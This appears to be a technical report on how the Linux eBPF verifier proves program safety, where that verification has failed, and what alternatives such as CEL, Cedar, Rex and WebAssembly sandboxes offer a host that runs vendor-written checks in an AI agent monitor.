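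The eBPF verifier must establish, among other things, that a program stays within the memory it may use, returns whatever it borrows from the kernel, keeps kernel addresses secret, and finishes (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*).

The verifier first checks the program's control flow by working out which instruction can follow which. It rejects a program if some of its instructions can never run, since an attacker might find a use for them. Until 2019 it also rejected any program containing a loop.

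In the second step, the verifier simulates every path through the program, one instruction at a time, and records what each register could contain at each point. When a test could go either way, it copies its record, follows one branch and queues the other. For example, if a register holds a number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier continues with 21 to 30 on one branch and 10 to 20 on the other.

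The record has two parts, a type and a range. The type shows whether the register holds a plain number or a pointer (a memory address), and what kind of thing a pointer leads to. At the start, one register holds a pointer to the program's input and the verifier treats the others as empty, so it rejects a program that reads one of them before filling it. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of adding two valid pointers. The result is not a valid address, so the verifier reclassifies it as a plain number, and the program can't use it to access memory. For numbers, the range gives the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values are known.

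According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, each type of program may call only the kernel functions on its own list, most of which are known as helpers. For instance, a program that traces the kernel's activity may call a helper that reads arbitrary memory, but a program that handles network traffic may not. The verifier checks that the arguments to each call have the right types. If a program gets a lock from a helper, the verifier checks every path that follows and rejects the program if any path ends without releasing the lock. The verifier does not analyse the helpers' own code, so the proof depends on the helpers being correct.

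### One short program

Suppose an administrator has a table of sixteen one-byte entries, numbered 0 to 15, in which a value of 1 means "refuse". A program at a security hook uses a number from its input to choose an entry.

1. *Read one byte of the input into register A.* The verifier confirms that this type of program may read that byte. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, so the verifier records that range for A.
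2. *If A is greater than 15, return 0 and stop.* Either outcome is possible, so the verifier splits its record. On the first branch A is between 16 and 255, and the program ends with a legal answer. On the second, A is between 0 and 15.
3. *Read entry A of the table into register B.* Every value in A's range is the number of a real entry, so the read is safe. The verifier does not track what the table contains, and records 0 to 255 for B.
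4. *If B is 1, return −1, which refuses the operation. Otherwise return 0.* Both answers are legal at this hook. No branches remain in the queue, and the kernel loads the program.

Without step 2, A could still be 255 when the program reads the table, so the verifier would reject the program. It would do so even if the real input never went above 15, because it analyzes only the code. It would also reject a program that mistakenly tested for "greater than 16", since A could then be 16, one place past the end of the table. A developer testing only ordinary inputs could easily miss that error.

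Network programs follow the same pattern. In the kernel documentation's example, a program may read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet only after testing that the packet has at least 14 bytes.

### How the verifier makes sure a program finishes

A program without loops or recursion always finishes, because each step moves it closer to the end. The early BPF verifier relied on this and rejected any program with a loop. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, called this ban effective but "heavy-handed", because it ruled out many useful programs. Programmers got around it by having the compiler write out the loop's body once for each repetition, but this made programs longer and wasn't always possible.

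Even without loops, the analysis could take too long. Twenty yes-or-no tests in a row create just over a million (2²⁰) possible paths. The verifier avoids much of this work by pruning. When it reaches an instruction it has examined before, it compares its current record with the earlier ones. If an accepted record covers every possibility in the current one, the rest of the path must be safe too, and the verifier skips it.

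The verifier also limits how many instructions it will examine across all paths, and it rejects the program if it reaches that limit before finishing. *bpf* (Starovoitov, 2019), a kernel change from March of that year, raised the limit from 131,072 instructions to one million. Speed improvements had made this practical, as a typical machine could by then examine a million instructions in about a tenth of a second. Before those improvements, a specially written program could keep the verifier busy for several seconds. The limit therefore protects the host from long verification as well as from the program.

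Bounded loops followed in June 2019 and first shipped in Linux 5.3. In a second *bpf* change, Starovoitov (2019) had the verifier simulate every repetition of a loop, so repeating twenty instructions a hundred times uses at least 2,000 instructions of the budget. The verifier doesn't have to distinguish an endless loop from a very long one, because it rejects any loop that exhausts the budget.

Some loops have no fixed number of repetitions, such as one that goes through every item in a kernel list. In these loops, the program must fetch each item through a special helper that is guaranteed to run out eventually. The verifier then only has to show that further repetitions lead to no program state it hasn't already checked.

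### What the proof costs authors

The budget counts the instructions the verifier examines, not the length of the program, so authors find it hard to predict whether a program will fit. Starovoitov reported that adding debugging statements sometimes made the verifier accept a program, while removing code made it reject one. Some applications compiled a program with a large maximum size, tried to load it, and recompiled it with smaller maximums until the kernel accepted it. The kernel's documentation still says that trying to load a program is "the only way to know" whether the verifier will accept it.

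*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies 72 cases, in the histories of several eBPF projects including the networking tools Cilium and Katran, where developers changed a safe program to satisfy the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In another 22, they rearranged the source code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could analyse. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, needed two eBPF programs in principle but had to write seven, and had to limit the size of the data BMC could handle. The verifier's limits have loosened since then.

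Jia and colleagues looked only for safe programs that had trouble with the verifier, so their study doesn't show how often the verifier is wrong. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They collected 936 reports of possible rejections from question sites, project histories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 of them on one recent kernel. The program had a real bug in 191 cases, and the source code was correct in the other 44 (19%). Of those 44 rejections, the compiler caused 18, the programmer's setup caused 14, and the verifier's own limitations caused 12 (5% of the 235). People are more likely to report a puzzling rejection than an obvious one, so these percentages may be too high.

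Authors find it harder to work out why the verifier rejected their program. Nearly half of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced returned the same general error code, and the most common message had nine causes. The message identifies the instruction where the analysis stopped, but the mistake is often much earlier. These messages were also hard for language models to use. Given the verifier's log, one mid-sized model repaired 22 of 75 faulty programs on its first attempt. It repaired 38 when a clearer diagnosis replaced the log. The researchers did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

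The current Linux eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs because they contain an unsafe instruction on a branch that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five such test programs and proposes an additional test that recognises these branches. With it, the verifier accepted all five programs and gave the same verdicts as before on 5,563 other test cases, while taking about 1.5% longer.

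Loops remain a more serious obstacle. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, told a meeting of kernel developers that even modest nested loops can exhaust the verifier's million-instruction budget. If each of two nested loops repeats a thousand times, the inner body runs a million times. Most programs stay far below the limit. Of 6,705 programs in four test collections, only 382 (6%) required the verifier to examine more than 10,000 instructions. But these collections consist largely of programs the verifier had already accepted, so they leave out whatever developers had to cut or abandon.

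Zingerman is working on a way to check a simple loop for its whole range of values at once. If a counter goes from 0 to 999, the verifier would treat it as "any number from 0 to 999" and go through the body twice instead of a thousand times. An early version at least halved the work for 89 of the 382 demanding programs. But it also rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts, five of them because they reached the million-instruction limit. This is a serious obstacle to adoption, because the kernel's developers promise that new versions will accept every program that older ones did. Starovoitov wrote in *Rust-BPF updates* (October 2026) that a "more fundamental rewrite is still necessary" for the verifier to support all of Rust.

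### When the author supplies the proof

The verifier tracks each register's range separately, so it loses the relationships between them, and more computing time wouldn't fix this. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and may take up the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so it can never go past the end of the buffer. The verifier records only that the second record's start and length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program even though it is safe.

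Two research projects, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, let the author's side fill this gap with a proof. When the verifier can't establish that a step in the program is safe, it writes down the claim that the program reaches that step and fails the safety test, and a solver outside the kernel tries to disprove it. For the buffer program, the proof is 33 steps long and takes 852 bytes. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because it checks each step of the proof itself, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In BCF the kernel pauses while the solver works, while in Proof-Carrying BPF the compiler prepares the proofs in advance. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have made thousands of previously rejected programs acceptable.

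An AI monitor's owner might find this division of labour attractive, since the vendor would do the hard work of producing the proof and the host would only check it. But the owner also has to trust the proof checker, and a mistake in it could let an unsafe program through.

### Languages too weak to misbehave

A host can avoid most of this analysis if authors write their checks in a language that cannot express the dangerous operations. Kubernetes offers one, the Common Expression Language (CEL), as an alternative to the admission webhooks whose outages locked up several clusters. Google designed CEL for short conditions, and the Kubernetes API server evaluates the rules itself, so they don't depend on a separate service that could go down. A CEL rule can compare values, do arithmetic and go through the items in a list. It cannot modify the object it examines or contain an open-ended loop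 or a function that calls itself.

Every CEL rule therefore finishes, but it may take a long time. A rule that compares each of 10,000 items with every other item makes about 100 million comparisons. Kubernetes therefore limits how much computation rules may use. When an administrator attaches CEL rules to a new type of object, the API server estimates the computation they would need in the worst case, using the maximum sizes the administrator has declared for lists and pieces of text. It rejects the rules if the estimate is too high. If the administrator has declared no maximum, the server assumes a very large one and may reject a rule that would need little computation in practice. Declaring a realistic maximum usually fixes this, and is much simpler than rearranging a program to satisfy the eBPF verifier.

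The API server also measures how much computation a rule uses while it runs, and stops it with an error if it goes over its limit. The estimate might be wrong, and some admission rules apply to objects whose maximum sizes are unknown. If the server stops a rule partway, the rule gives no verdict, so the owner still has to decide whether it should fail open or closed.

Cedar, the policy language whose permit and forbid rules can tighten or loosen enforcement, has no loops, and its designers also left out features that would make policies hard to analyse. As a result, software can translate a set of Cedar policies into a logical formula and have a solver look for a request that meets some condition. If the payments vendor sends the invoice company a new version of its policies, the company could use the solver to look for a payment that the old version would forbid and the new one would not.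 The solver either finds such a payment or shows that none exists, which testing alone could not establish.

A third approach keeps eBPF but hides it from the user. Several existing languages let people write kernel programs without knowing eBPF, but their compilers can still produce bytecode that the verifier rejects. The user must then interpret an error about code they never wrote. In *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) argue that every valid program in such a language should pass the verifier. They propose building each program from a small set of basic operations, such as reading one piece of kernel data and passing it to an ordinary program outside the kernel. Because the set is finite, the language's developers can test every operation against the verifier in advance. The rest of the work can run outside the kernel, where the verifier's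 rules don't apply.

This guarantee can slow an application down. Solleza and colleagues used the approach to measure how long an application's requests to the kernel took. With only the basic operations in the kernel, the measurement reduced the application's throughput by about 73%. When the researchers moved more of the work into the kernel, as they hope a future compiler will do automatically, the loss fell to between 1% and 5%, the same range as for programs that an expert had tuned by hand. These programs only observed the system. A check that must return a verdict before an action goes ahead would also have to wait for the part outside the kernel to answer, and could again be left without a verdict.

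A language like CEL or Cedar could express the invoice company's spending cap, given the day's running total, but not its leaked-data check. A vendor with a complicated fraud detector would need a general-purpose language, and the company would have to choose between analyzing the code before loading it, as the verifier does, and confining it while it runs.

### What a harmless check can still get wrong

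The shortest useful test of any such proof is a two-instruction program that puts 0 in the result register and exits. The eBPF verifier accepts it because it touches no memory, has a single path and finishes at once. But at a security hook, this program allows every operation. Kubernetes also accepts a CEL rule that consists only of the word "true", which allows every request.

The sixteen-entry program has a less obvious version of this fault. It returns 0, meaning "no objection", for every number above 15. If the administrator wanted to refuse unknown numbers, the program is wrong, and an attacker can get past it by supplying 16. The verifier requires the test that keeps the read inside the table, but it accepts the program whether it allows or refuses numbers that fail that test.

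A check that always answers "deny" also passes a termination proof, which covers only the check's own running time. The check returns promptly every time, so it can't stall the host, but it stops all the agent's work as effectively as a crashed check that fails closed.

Safety is easier to prove than correctness because it has the same definition for every program. Reading past the end of a table, for example, is always an error. But whether a $4,200 payment should go ahead depends on the company's rules, and no analysis can compare a check with a rule that nobody has written down precisely. If the company writes a precise rule, such as "no single payment above $10,000", a tool like Cedar's can confirm that the policies enforce it. The company then has to make sure that the rule is the one it wanted. For a simple cap, writing the rule takes about as much effort as writing the check.

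The proof also offers limited protection against a malicious author. Jia and colleagues point out that eBPF's safety rules aim to stop programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel, not to stop attacks. In practice, eBPF's developers have given up on letting ordinary users load programs. A company that accepts checks from vendors it doesn't fully trust would be relying on verification more than those developers do.

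### Why a model prompt has no comparable proof

If a check is a prompt to a language model, the host can still prove some things regardless of the prompt's wording, because they are facts about the host's own code. The prompt is only text, so it can't write to the host's memory. The host can stop waiting after a fixed time and accept only the four permitted verdicts. If the model can use tools while it decides, the host can also restrict those.

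The host can't trace a prompt to its possible verdicts the way the verifier traces a program. The verifier covers all 256 values of an input byte with one range because each instruction has a simple and exact effect on that range. The arithmetic inside a language model is also exact, but one verdict can depend on billions of calculations, and nobody has a way to summarise "every email a customer might write" that stays precise enough through all of them to show which verdicts are possible. The prompt also doesn't divide the emails into separate branches, because an email's text can affect how the model applies the instructions.

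Even a better method of analysis would need an exactly defined property to prove, such as "less than 16", and "contains personal data" has no exact definition. A proof would also apply to only one version of the model. An eBPF program's instructions stay fixed once the kernel has loaded it, but a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged prompt, and the host would then need a new proof.

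## Where has verification before loading failed, and what was done about it?

Programs that passed the eBPF verifier have crashed the Linux kernel, exposed its memory and stalled it. Some passed because of mistakes in the verifier. Others did damage through kernel functions that the verifier doesn't examine, ran for far too long, or were harmless alone but unsafe alongside other programs. Linux's developers have fixed individual bugs and, by default, no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs. Researchers have built safer languages and protections that work while a program runs, but none of these covers all four kinds of failure.

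### How many bugs, and where

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 security-related fixes to eBPF in the Linux kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022. Of these, 22 were in the verifier and 18 in the helper functions that programs may call.

A larger count comes from syzbot, a service that continuously tests Linux with automatically generated inputs. According to *SoK*, a 2025 review of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, syzbot had reported 325 eBPF bugs involving memory errors since 2016. Syzbot found 169 of them from 2023 onwards, and 45 were still unfixed. *SoK* counts all of these as verifier failures, because each test program had to pass the verifier before triggering a bug.

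An acceptable program can trigger a mistake elsewhere in the kernel, so the verifier is not responsible for every eBPF flaw. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 flaws from 2016 to 2025 and assigned each one to a part of eBPF. They placed 1,851 (67%) in the runtime, which executes programs and manages the data they use, and 520 (19%) in the verifier. Another 222 (8%) were in the compiler that turns bytecode into machine code, and the rest were in related tools outside the kernel. Because 88% of the entries came from the kernel's record of fixes, the total probably includes some bugs that no attacker could have used.

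None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the harmful programs that the verifier rejected. The rise since 2023 may also partly reflect more testing and more eBPF code to test.

### Mistakes in the verifier

The vulnerability CVE-2022-23222 came from an incomplete list of pointer types. Some helpers return a pointer that may be null, meaning it points to nothing, and a program must test for this before using it. The verifier forbade arithmetic on such pointers before the test, but only for the types on its list. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type, and developers did not add it to the list. As a result, the verifier's record of a register could differ from the register's actual value, and an ordinary user could exploit the difference to take control of the machine. Chen and colleagues conclude that run-time checks can't reliably catch this kind of mistake, so the fix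 has to be in the verifier's rules.

Another flaw, CVE-2023-2163, was in pruning, the shortcut that lets the verifier skip a path if an earlier check already covers it. The verifier failed to track that one register's value depended on another's, so it skipped an unsafe path as if it had already approved it. A program could then write to kernel memory outside its own. Developers corrected the tracking and kept the shortcut.

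CVE-2021-4204 came from a missing rule in the verifier. When a program passes a helper a pointer to memory, it usually also passes the memory's size, and the verifier checks that the two match. Two helpers took a pointer but no size, and the verifier skipped this check instead of rejecting the program. Huang and colleagues recommend that the verifier reject any program that doesn't supply enough information to prove its safety.

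The verifier has also grown, from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024, according to *SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024). Part of this growth comes from supporting programs that the verifier used to reject. Huang and colleagues report that supporting one kind of loop took 595 lines. Each such change gives program authors more freedom, but a mistake in the added code could let an unsafe program through.

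### Functions outside the proof

Even a perfect verifier would leave the problem that Jia and colleagues stressed most in 2023: verification does not cover a helper's own code. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers. The simplest one calls no other kernel functions, while the most complicated one leads to 4,845. About half (52%) lead to 30 or more other functions, and about a third (34.5%) to 500 or more.

These figures measure complexity rather than faults, so the researchers also tested whether a program could use a helper to bypass the verifier's guarantees. They wrote a program that passed the verifier and then crashed the kernel. It gave a helper a data structure containing a null pointer, which the verifier missed because it did not check pointers inside the structure. The same bug also let an attacker read any part of the kernel's memory. The researchers reported it and proposed wrapping such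 helpers in code that guarantees valid pointers.

They also argue that the verifier's strictness makes the problem worse. When programmers can't write something in a form the verifier accepts, kernel developers often add a helper to do it for them. Linux was gaining about 50 helpers every two years. A stricter verifier could therefore move work from code that Linux checks to code it doesn't.

Later figures from Chen and colleagues support this argument, but suggest that helpers are only a small part of the unverified code that goes wrong. Of the 642 flaws they examined in detail, they attributed 58 to helpers and 114 to the verifier. Another 135 came from simultaneous operations interfering with each other, and 100 were in other parts of the kernel that eBPF programs could reach, which the verifier does not examine either. The verifier also does not check the compiler's output, and in 2021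 a compiler bug let a verified program control what the kernel executed next.

### Programs that run too long

The verifier is meant to guarantee that a program will finish, but not that it will finish soon. Its million-instruction limit applies to the instructions it examines, and a program can execute far more. One helper runs part of a program repeatedly, and a program can nest these loops. In 2023, Jia and colleagues used this helper to write a verified program whose running time they could set. They ran it for 800 seconds and calculated that a larger version could run for millions of years.

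The program held a lock for as long as it ran. The kernel depends on programs releasing this lock promptly, so parts of the kernel stalled. Preventing such stalls requires a limit on actual running time and a safe way to stop a program that exceeds it.

### Programs that are safe only alone

Each eBPF program may use up to 512 bytes of the kernel's stack, a small area of memory where running functions keep their working data. The verifier enforces this limit for each program separately. But *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting* (Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, 2024) points out that programs can nest. For example, a program may call a helper that calls another kernel function, to which an administrator has attached a second program. Both programs and the functions between them then share one stack, and the verifier has not checked how much of it they use in total.

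The kernel stack on ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers holds 16 kilobytes. Thirty-two nested programs using their full stack allowance would fill it even if the helpers between them used none, so in practice fewer programs can fill it. An overflow can crash the kernel or corrupt its memory.

Chintamaneni and colleagues propose a fix but do not test it. Linux would record which functions each helper can call and how much stack they need, and update the record whenever someone attaches a program. The verifier could then reject a program that would let some chain of calls overflow the stack. For the most complicated helpers, this method might overestimate stack use and block safe programs, so the researchers expect it to work for a simpler subset. Kernel developers were considering moving programs' variables off the stack, which would delay an overflow but not rule it out.

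Programs can also interfere through shared data. For instance, a firewall program may keep its list of blocked addresses in a table that another privileged program can change. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) is a manager that analyses every path through a program before loading it and detects when two programs could access the same memory. The analysis usually takes less than 30 seconds, but that would still be too slow for the kernel's own verifier, so KrakenGuard runs outside the kernel and leaves the verifier in place.

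### Fewer users and partial proofs

Linux's most direct response was to limit who can load programs. A kernel change in October 2021 made Linux refuse eBPF programs from ordinary users by default. Verifier bugs were one reason for this restriction. Another, according to Jia and colleagues, was that processors can leak data when they run instructions before it is clear whether those instructions are needed. Program analysis can't stop all of these leaks without making programs much slower.

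The restriction leaves many applications that run in containers without access to eBPF. Lim and Han observe that operators often get around this by running processes with more privileges, which undermines the restriction's purpose. Administrators can also turn the restriction off, and Huang and colleagues report that some vendors still depend on unprivileged programs. The restriction also doesn't prevent careless mistakes by authors who have permission.

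Other researchers have tried to prove that the verifier is correct. Some translated its C code for tracking number ranges into logical conditions and had a solver check them. According to Huang and colleagues, this work uncovered previously unknown bugs. The proofs cover only parts of the verifier, though. Lim and Han doubt that proofs can cover all of it, because nobody has formally defined what the verifier should do and its code keeps growing.

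### Rex and its overhead

The 2023 paper proposed retiring the verifier, and an overlapping team later built a system called Rex on that principle. Developers write their programs in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and Rex forbids the features that would let them bypass its protections. Programs reach the kernel only through a library of safe wrappers around the existing helpers. Rex enforces other properties while the program runs, including limits on stack use and running time.

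Rex programs have no complexity limit because nothing has to simulate every path through them. To test this, Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, the data cache that its developers had to split into seven eBPF programs to satisfy the verifier. The Rex version took 326 lines of code, compared with 513 for the original. The table compares runtime overhead.

| Measurement | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Running an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
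| Acquiring and releasing a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |
| Requests handled per second with BMC, eight processor cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |

The extra 53 nanoseconds for a lock come mainly from recording it so that Rex can release it if the program fails. Looking up an entry in a shared table also took a few nanoseconds longer. In the BMC test, time saved elsewhere more than made up for these delays, partly because the program no longer had to pass data between seven parts. The verifier's limits had severely constrained BMC, so other programs may gain less.

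With Rex, the kernel relies on the Rust compiler and no longer analyses programs itself. Lim and Han had criticised the 2023 proposal for this reliance. They put the Rust toolchain at about 1.6 million lines of code and note that it has had vulnerabilities. The kernel would also have to trust whoever signed each compiled program. Jia and colleagues accept relying on a compiler this large because Rex, like eBPF, is meant to prevent programming errors rather than attacks.

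### Certified compilation and hardware isolation

In *BeePL*, Priya, Besson and colleagues (2025) try to avoid relying on an unproven compiler. BeePL is a small language for eBPF programs in which every loop has a bound and programmers must handle a possible null pointer before using it. Where safety can't be established in advance, the compiler inserts a test. For example, one verifier flaw let programs divide by zero because the verifier checked a 64-bit number but the program divided by only half of its bits. BeePL's compiler adds a check on the number the program actually divides by. Priya and colleagues list ten known vulnerabilities that the language would prevent.

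BeePL's compiler first produces C code, which a second compiler turns into eBPF bytecode. A computer has checked the proof that this second step preserves the program's behaviour. The proofs about BeePL's own rules are on paper, and the code that reads the source text has no proof. BeePL also doesn't check stack use, so it would not prevent the nesting problem. A malicious author could bypass BeePL by writing bytecode directly, unless the host accepted only programs that a trusted BeePL compiler had produced.

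SafeBPF keeps the verifier but also confines each program's memory accesses to the program's own area, so an access the verifier wrongly approved can't reach the rest of the kernel. One version adjusts addresses in software so that they always fall inside this area. The other uses a feature of some ARM processors that labels pieces of memory and detects accesses through a pointer with the wrong label. SafeBPF slowed whole applications by at most 4% in tests.

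SafeBPF does not stop a program from using memory that the kernel has already freed, and it leaves unprotected some kernel objects that programs obtain through helpers. Huang and colleagues add that a confined program can still do damage by passing bad data to a helper.

How much SafeBPF helps depends partly on which flaws one counts. Lim and Han looked at 41 publicly listed eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023 and classed 28 (68%) as memory-safety problems. In Chen and colleagues' larger collection, memory-bounds errors made up only 27%, and that category includes some errors that SafeBPF would not stop.

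### Stopping a program partway

Stopping a program halfway can cause more harm than letting it finish. If the program holds a lock that nothing else releases, other parts of the kernel could wait for it indefinitely. The program may also hold a reference that keeps an object in memory, and if that reference is never released, the kernel would never free the object.

*When BPF programs need to die* (Sahu and Williams, Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) proposes a way to stop a running BPF program safely. The kernel would change the program's helper calls so that they no longer acquired resources or did slow work, while calls that release resources would still work. The program would then run quickly to its end and release whatever it held, because the verifier has already established that every path does so. Sahu and Williams acknowledged limitations and asked kernel developers to help refine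 the design.

Rex has no verifier, so it keeps a list of everything a program acquires. A timer on each processor regularly checks how long the current program has been running. If the program has exceeded its time limit, Rex diverts it to trusted code that releases everything on the list and returns an error to the kernel. Rex doesn't run clean-up code written by the program's author, because that code could fail too.

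If the time runs out while the program is inside a helper, Rex waits for the helper to return, since interrupting it could leave the kernel's records inconsistent. If the helper never returned, the program could run past its limit indefinitely. To avoid one cause of this, Rex lets a program hold only one lock at a time. Rex also can't interrupt programs that are handling certain urgent hardware signals.

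When a program fails, Rex removes it and any programs that share data with it from the kernel. Removing a network cache is reasonable because the computer can work without one. But if a host removed security checks this way, one timeout would leave every later action unchecked unless the host blocked those actions by other means. An attacker who could make one check time out might also disable others that shared its data. Rex currently supports tracing and networking programs, not programs at security hooks.

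### The case for keeping the verifier

Some harmful programs pass because the verifier was never designed to catch their faults. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) found nine bugs in widely used or published eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. One tool that records the commands users type also sent out leftover data from kernel memory, which revealed where the kernel was in memory. Linux deliberately lets privileged tracing programs read stack memory they haven't filled, and relies on the programmer to fill it first.

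BMC had a different bug. It sometimes returned 2, which means "pass" at one network hook but "drop" at the hook where BMC was running. The verifier accepted it because passing and dropping were both legal. BMC's developers have not yet fixed this bug, but the developers of the other programs have fixed the remaining eight.

Dasu and colleagues conclude that developers should check the source code as well as verify the bytecode. An unsafe program would then have to get past two independent analyses. SafeBPF and KrakenGuard also keep the verifier. Patel and colleagues depend on its restrictions, because programs with bounded loops are much easier for their tool to analyse.

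There is also evidence that the verifier catches many real mistakes, since genuine bugs caused most of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced. In 157 public eBPF programs, Huang and colleagues were unable to prove the safety of between 1.6% and 3.7% of memory operations, compared with 8.8% in a set of ordinary C programs. The verifier probably explains only part of the difference, since eBPF programs are also shorter and simpler. But the low figure suggests that a host could add run-time checks to just the doubtful operations, with much less overhead than checking all of them.

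Developers do fix the verifier's bugs, and all 40 bugs in the 2023 count came from fixes they had already made. But Lim and Han cite a study which found that vulnerabilities stay in the Linux kernel for an average of 1,800 days, nearly five years, before developers address them.

The two sides agree on more than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Jia and colleagues accept that Rex and eBPF can coexist, with Rex used for large programs that the verifier handles badly. Few of these researchers would rely on the verifier alone for protection.

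### What this means for a host that relies on verification alone

Suppose the invoice company verifies each vendor's check and then runs it inside the monitor with no other protection. The spending cap needs the day's total for each supplier, so the company provides a function that looks it up. This function is the equivalent of a helper, and verifying the vendor's check does not cover it. If the function mishandles an unusual supplier name, a verified check could still crash the monitor. The company would need to test such functions as carefully as its base checks and offer as few as possible, though Linux's experience suggests that vendors would keep asking for more.

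The company would also need to limit how long each check can run, even one it had proved would finish. A check is easier to stop if it holds nothing that other parts of the monitor need. For instance, Claude Code can end a command handler without having to release a lock inside its own process.

Limits on individual checks are not enough either, because delays add up when a host runs checks one after another, as Kubernetes does with mutating webhooks. The company's lookup function might also trigger a hook, so one check could start another or start itself again. Verifying the checks one at a time would not reveal this.

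Mistakes in the verifier matter most when a check's author is malicious, because an attacker can search for a mistake and write a check to exploit it. A fix protects the company only after the company installs it and verifies its existing checks again. Until then, a malicious check could use the mistake to change the list of approved suppliers, unless the company also has a barrier that doesn't depend on the verifier's analysis.

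## What does running a check in a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox limits what a check can reach while it runs, so it can protect the host even if verification missed a fault or nobody verified the check. A suitable sandbox stops a check from editing the supplier list, using up the machine's memory or running forever. But the check still has to read the action it judges, the host still acts on the check's verdict, and the agent may read any text the check returns.

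### Five places to run a check

A check can run inside the host's process, in a separate process on the same machine, in a WebAssembly sandbox, in a container or virtual machine, or on a remote server. A container is a group of processes that share the machine's kernel but have a restricted view of its files and network. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware.

| Where the check runs | What a fault can reach | What bounds its time and memory | Added delay |
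|---|---|---|---|
| Host's process | Everything in the process | Nothing outside the check, so a stuck check holds up the host's thread | About 1 nanosecond for a plain function call |
| Separate process | Whatever files and networks its user account can reach | The operating system, and the host can end the process | Roughly 40 microseconds if the process is already running |
| WebAssembly sandbox | Its own memory and the functions the host supplies | An instruction budget or a clock, and a memory limit | 12% fewer requests per second in one web server |
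| Container or virtual machine | Whatever the owner shares with it | Limits on the whole container or machine | At least that of a separate process, plus start-up |
| Remote server | The data the host sends | The host can stop waiting, but the vendor controls the rest | A network round trip, for which Copilot Studio allows one second |

*Extending Applications Safely and Efficiently* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three serious failures caused by faults inside the host's process. An endless loop in an extension to the web server Nginx caused an outage at the video site Bilibili. A memory error in the module that runs Lua scripts inside the Apache web server crashed the server, and another, in a Lua script, let attackers run their own code in the Redis database. Lua is meant to confine scripts, but it leaves the host program to catch unsafe behaviour, and hosts often do this badly.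 The researchers propose stating each extension's limits outside the host's code and having a separate system enforce them.

The estimate for a separate process comes from tests of FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process act as a file system. Each request for information about a file goes through the kernel to that process and back. A hundred thousand requests took 3.65 seconds, or about 37 microseconds each. When an extension inside the program making the requests cached the results, each took about 2 microseconds. Claude Code starts a new process for each command handler, which takes longer than contacting one that is already running.

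These differences matter to a web server that handles hundreds of thousands of requests per second. An agent usually waits seconds for its model to propose a tool call, so twenty round trips of 37 microseconds, less than a millisecond in total, would not be noticeable. Speed is therefore a weak reason to run a vendor's code inside the host's process for an agent monitor.

A container protects the host only if its owner configures it well. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined twelve AI agents built for security testing and took over the user's machine in ten cases. Three of the ten agents had no sandbox. The other seven ran in containers that had unnecessary privileges and were poorly separated from one another. They recommend giving each container only the access its job requires, and designing the rest of the system as if the model inside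 were malicious.

### How WebAssembly confines a check

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can run on many kinds of machine. A compiler turns code written in a language such as C++ or Rust into a WebAssembly module, and a program called a runtime executes it. WebAssembly applies the same limits whatever language the author used, unlike Rex, which relies on the rules of Rust.

The runtime gives each module its own block of memory. Every address the module uses is a position within that block, and the runtime stops the module if it tries to read or write outside it. The supplier list is elsewhere in the host's memory, so the module has no address for it.

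A module can do arithmetic on its own, but for anything else it has to call a function the host supplies. The Bytecode Alliance's *Introduction* to Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, describes WASI, a standard set of these functions for files, networks, clocks and random numbers. The host controls which of them a module receives, so a module without a network function can't open a connection.

Suppose the payments vendor supplies the spending cap as a WebAssembly module. The host copies the supplier's account number and the amount, $4,200, into the module's memory. The module calls the one host function it can call, which returns the day's total for that supplier, $7,000. It adds the two amounts, compares the sum with the $10,000 cap and returns the code for "deny". A bug in the module could corrupt its own memory and produce the wrong verdict, but it could not change the host's records.

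Confining memory does not stop an endless loop. In a Bytecode Alliance (2025) discussion, Lann Martin points out that Wasmtime by default lets a busy module block the thread it runs on. The host has to turn on one of two ways to interrupt it:

- *Fuel* is an instruction budget. Most instructions use one unit, and Wasmtime stops the module when the budget runs out.
- *Epochs* rely on a counter that the host increases at regular intervals. The module's compiled code checks the counter as it runs. When the counter reaches a deadline, the host can stop the module, extend the deadline or let other work run first.

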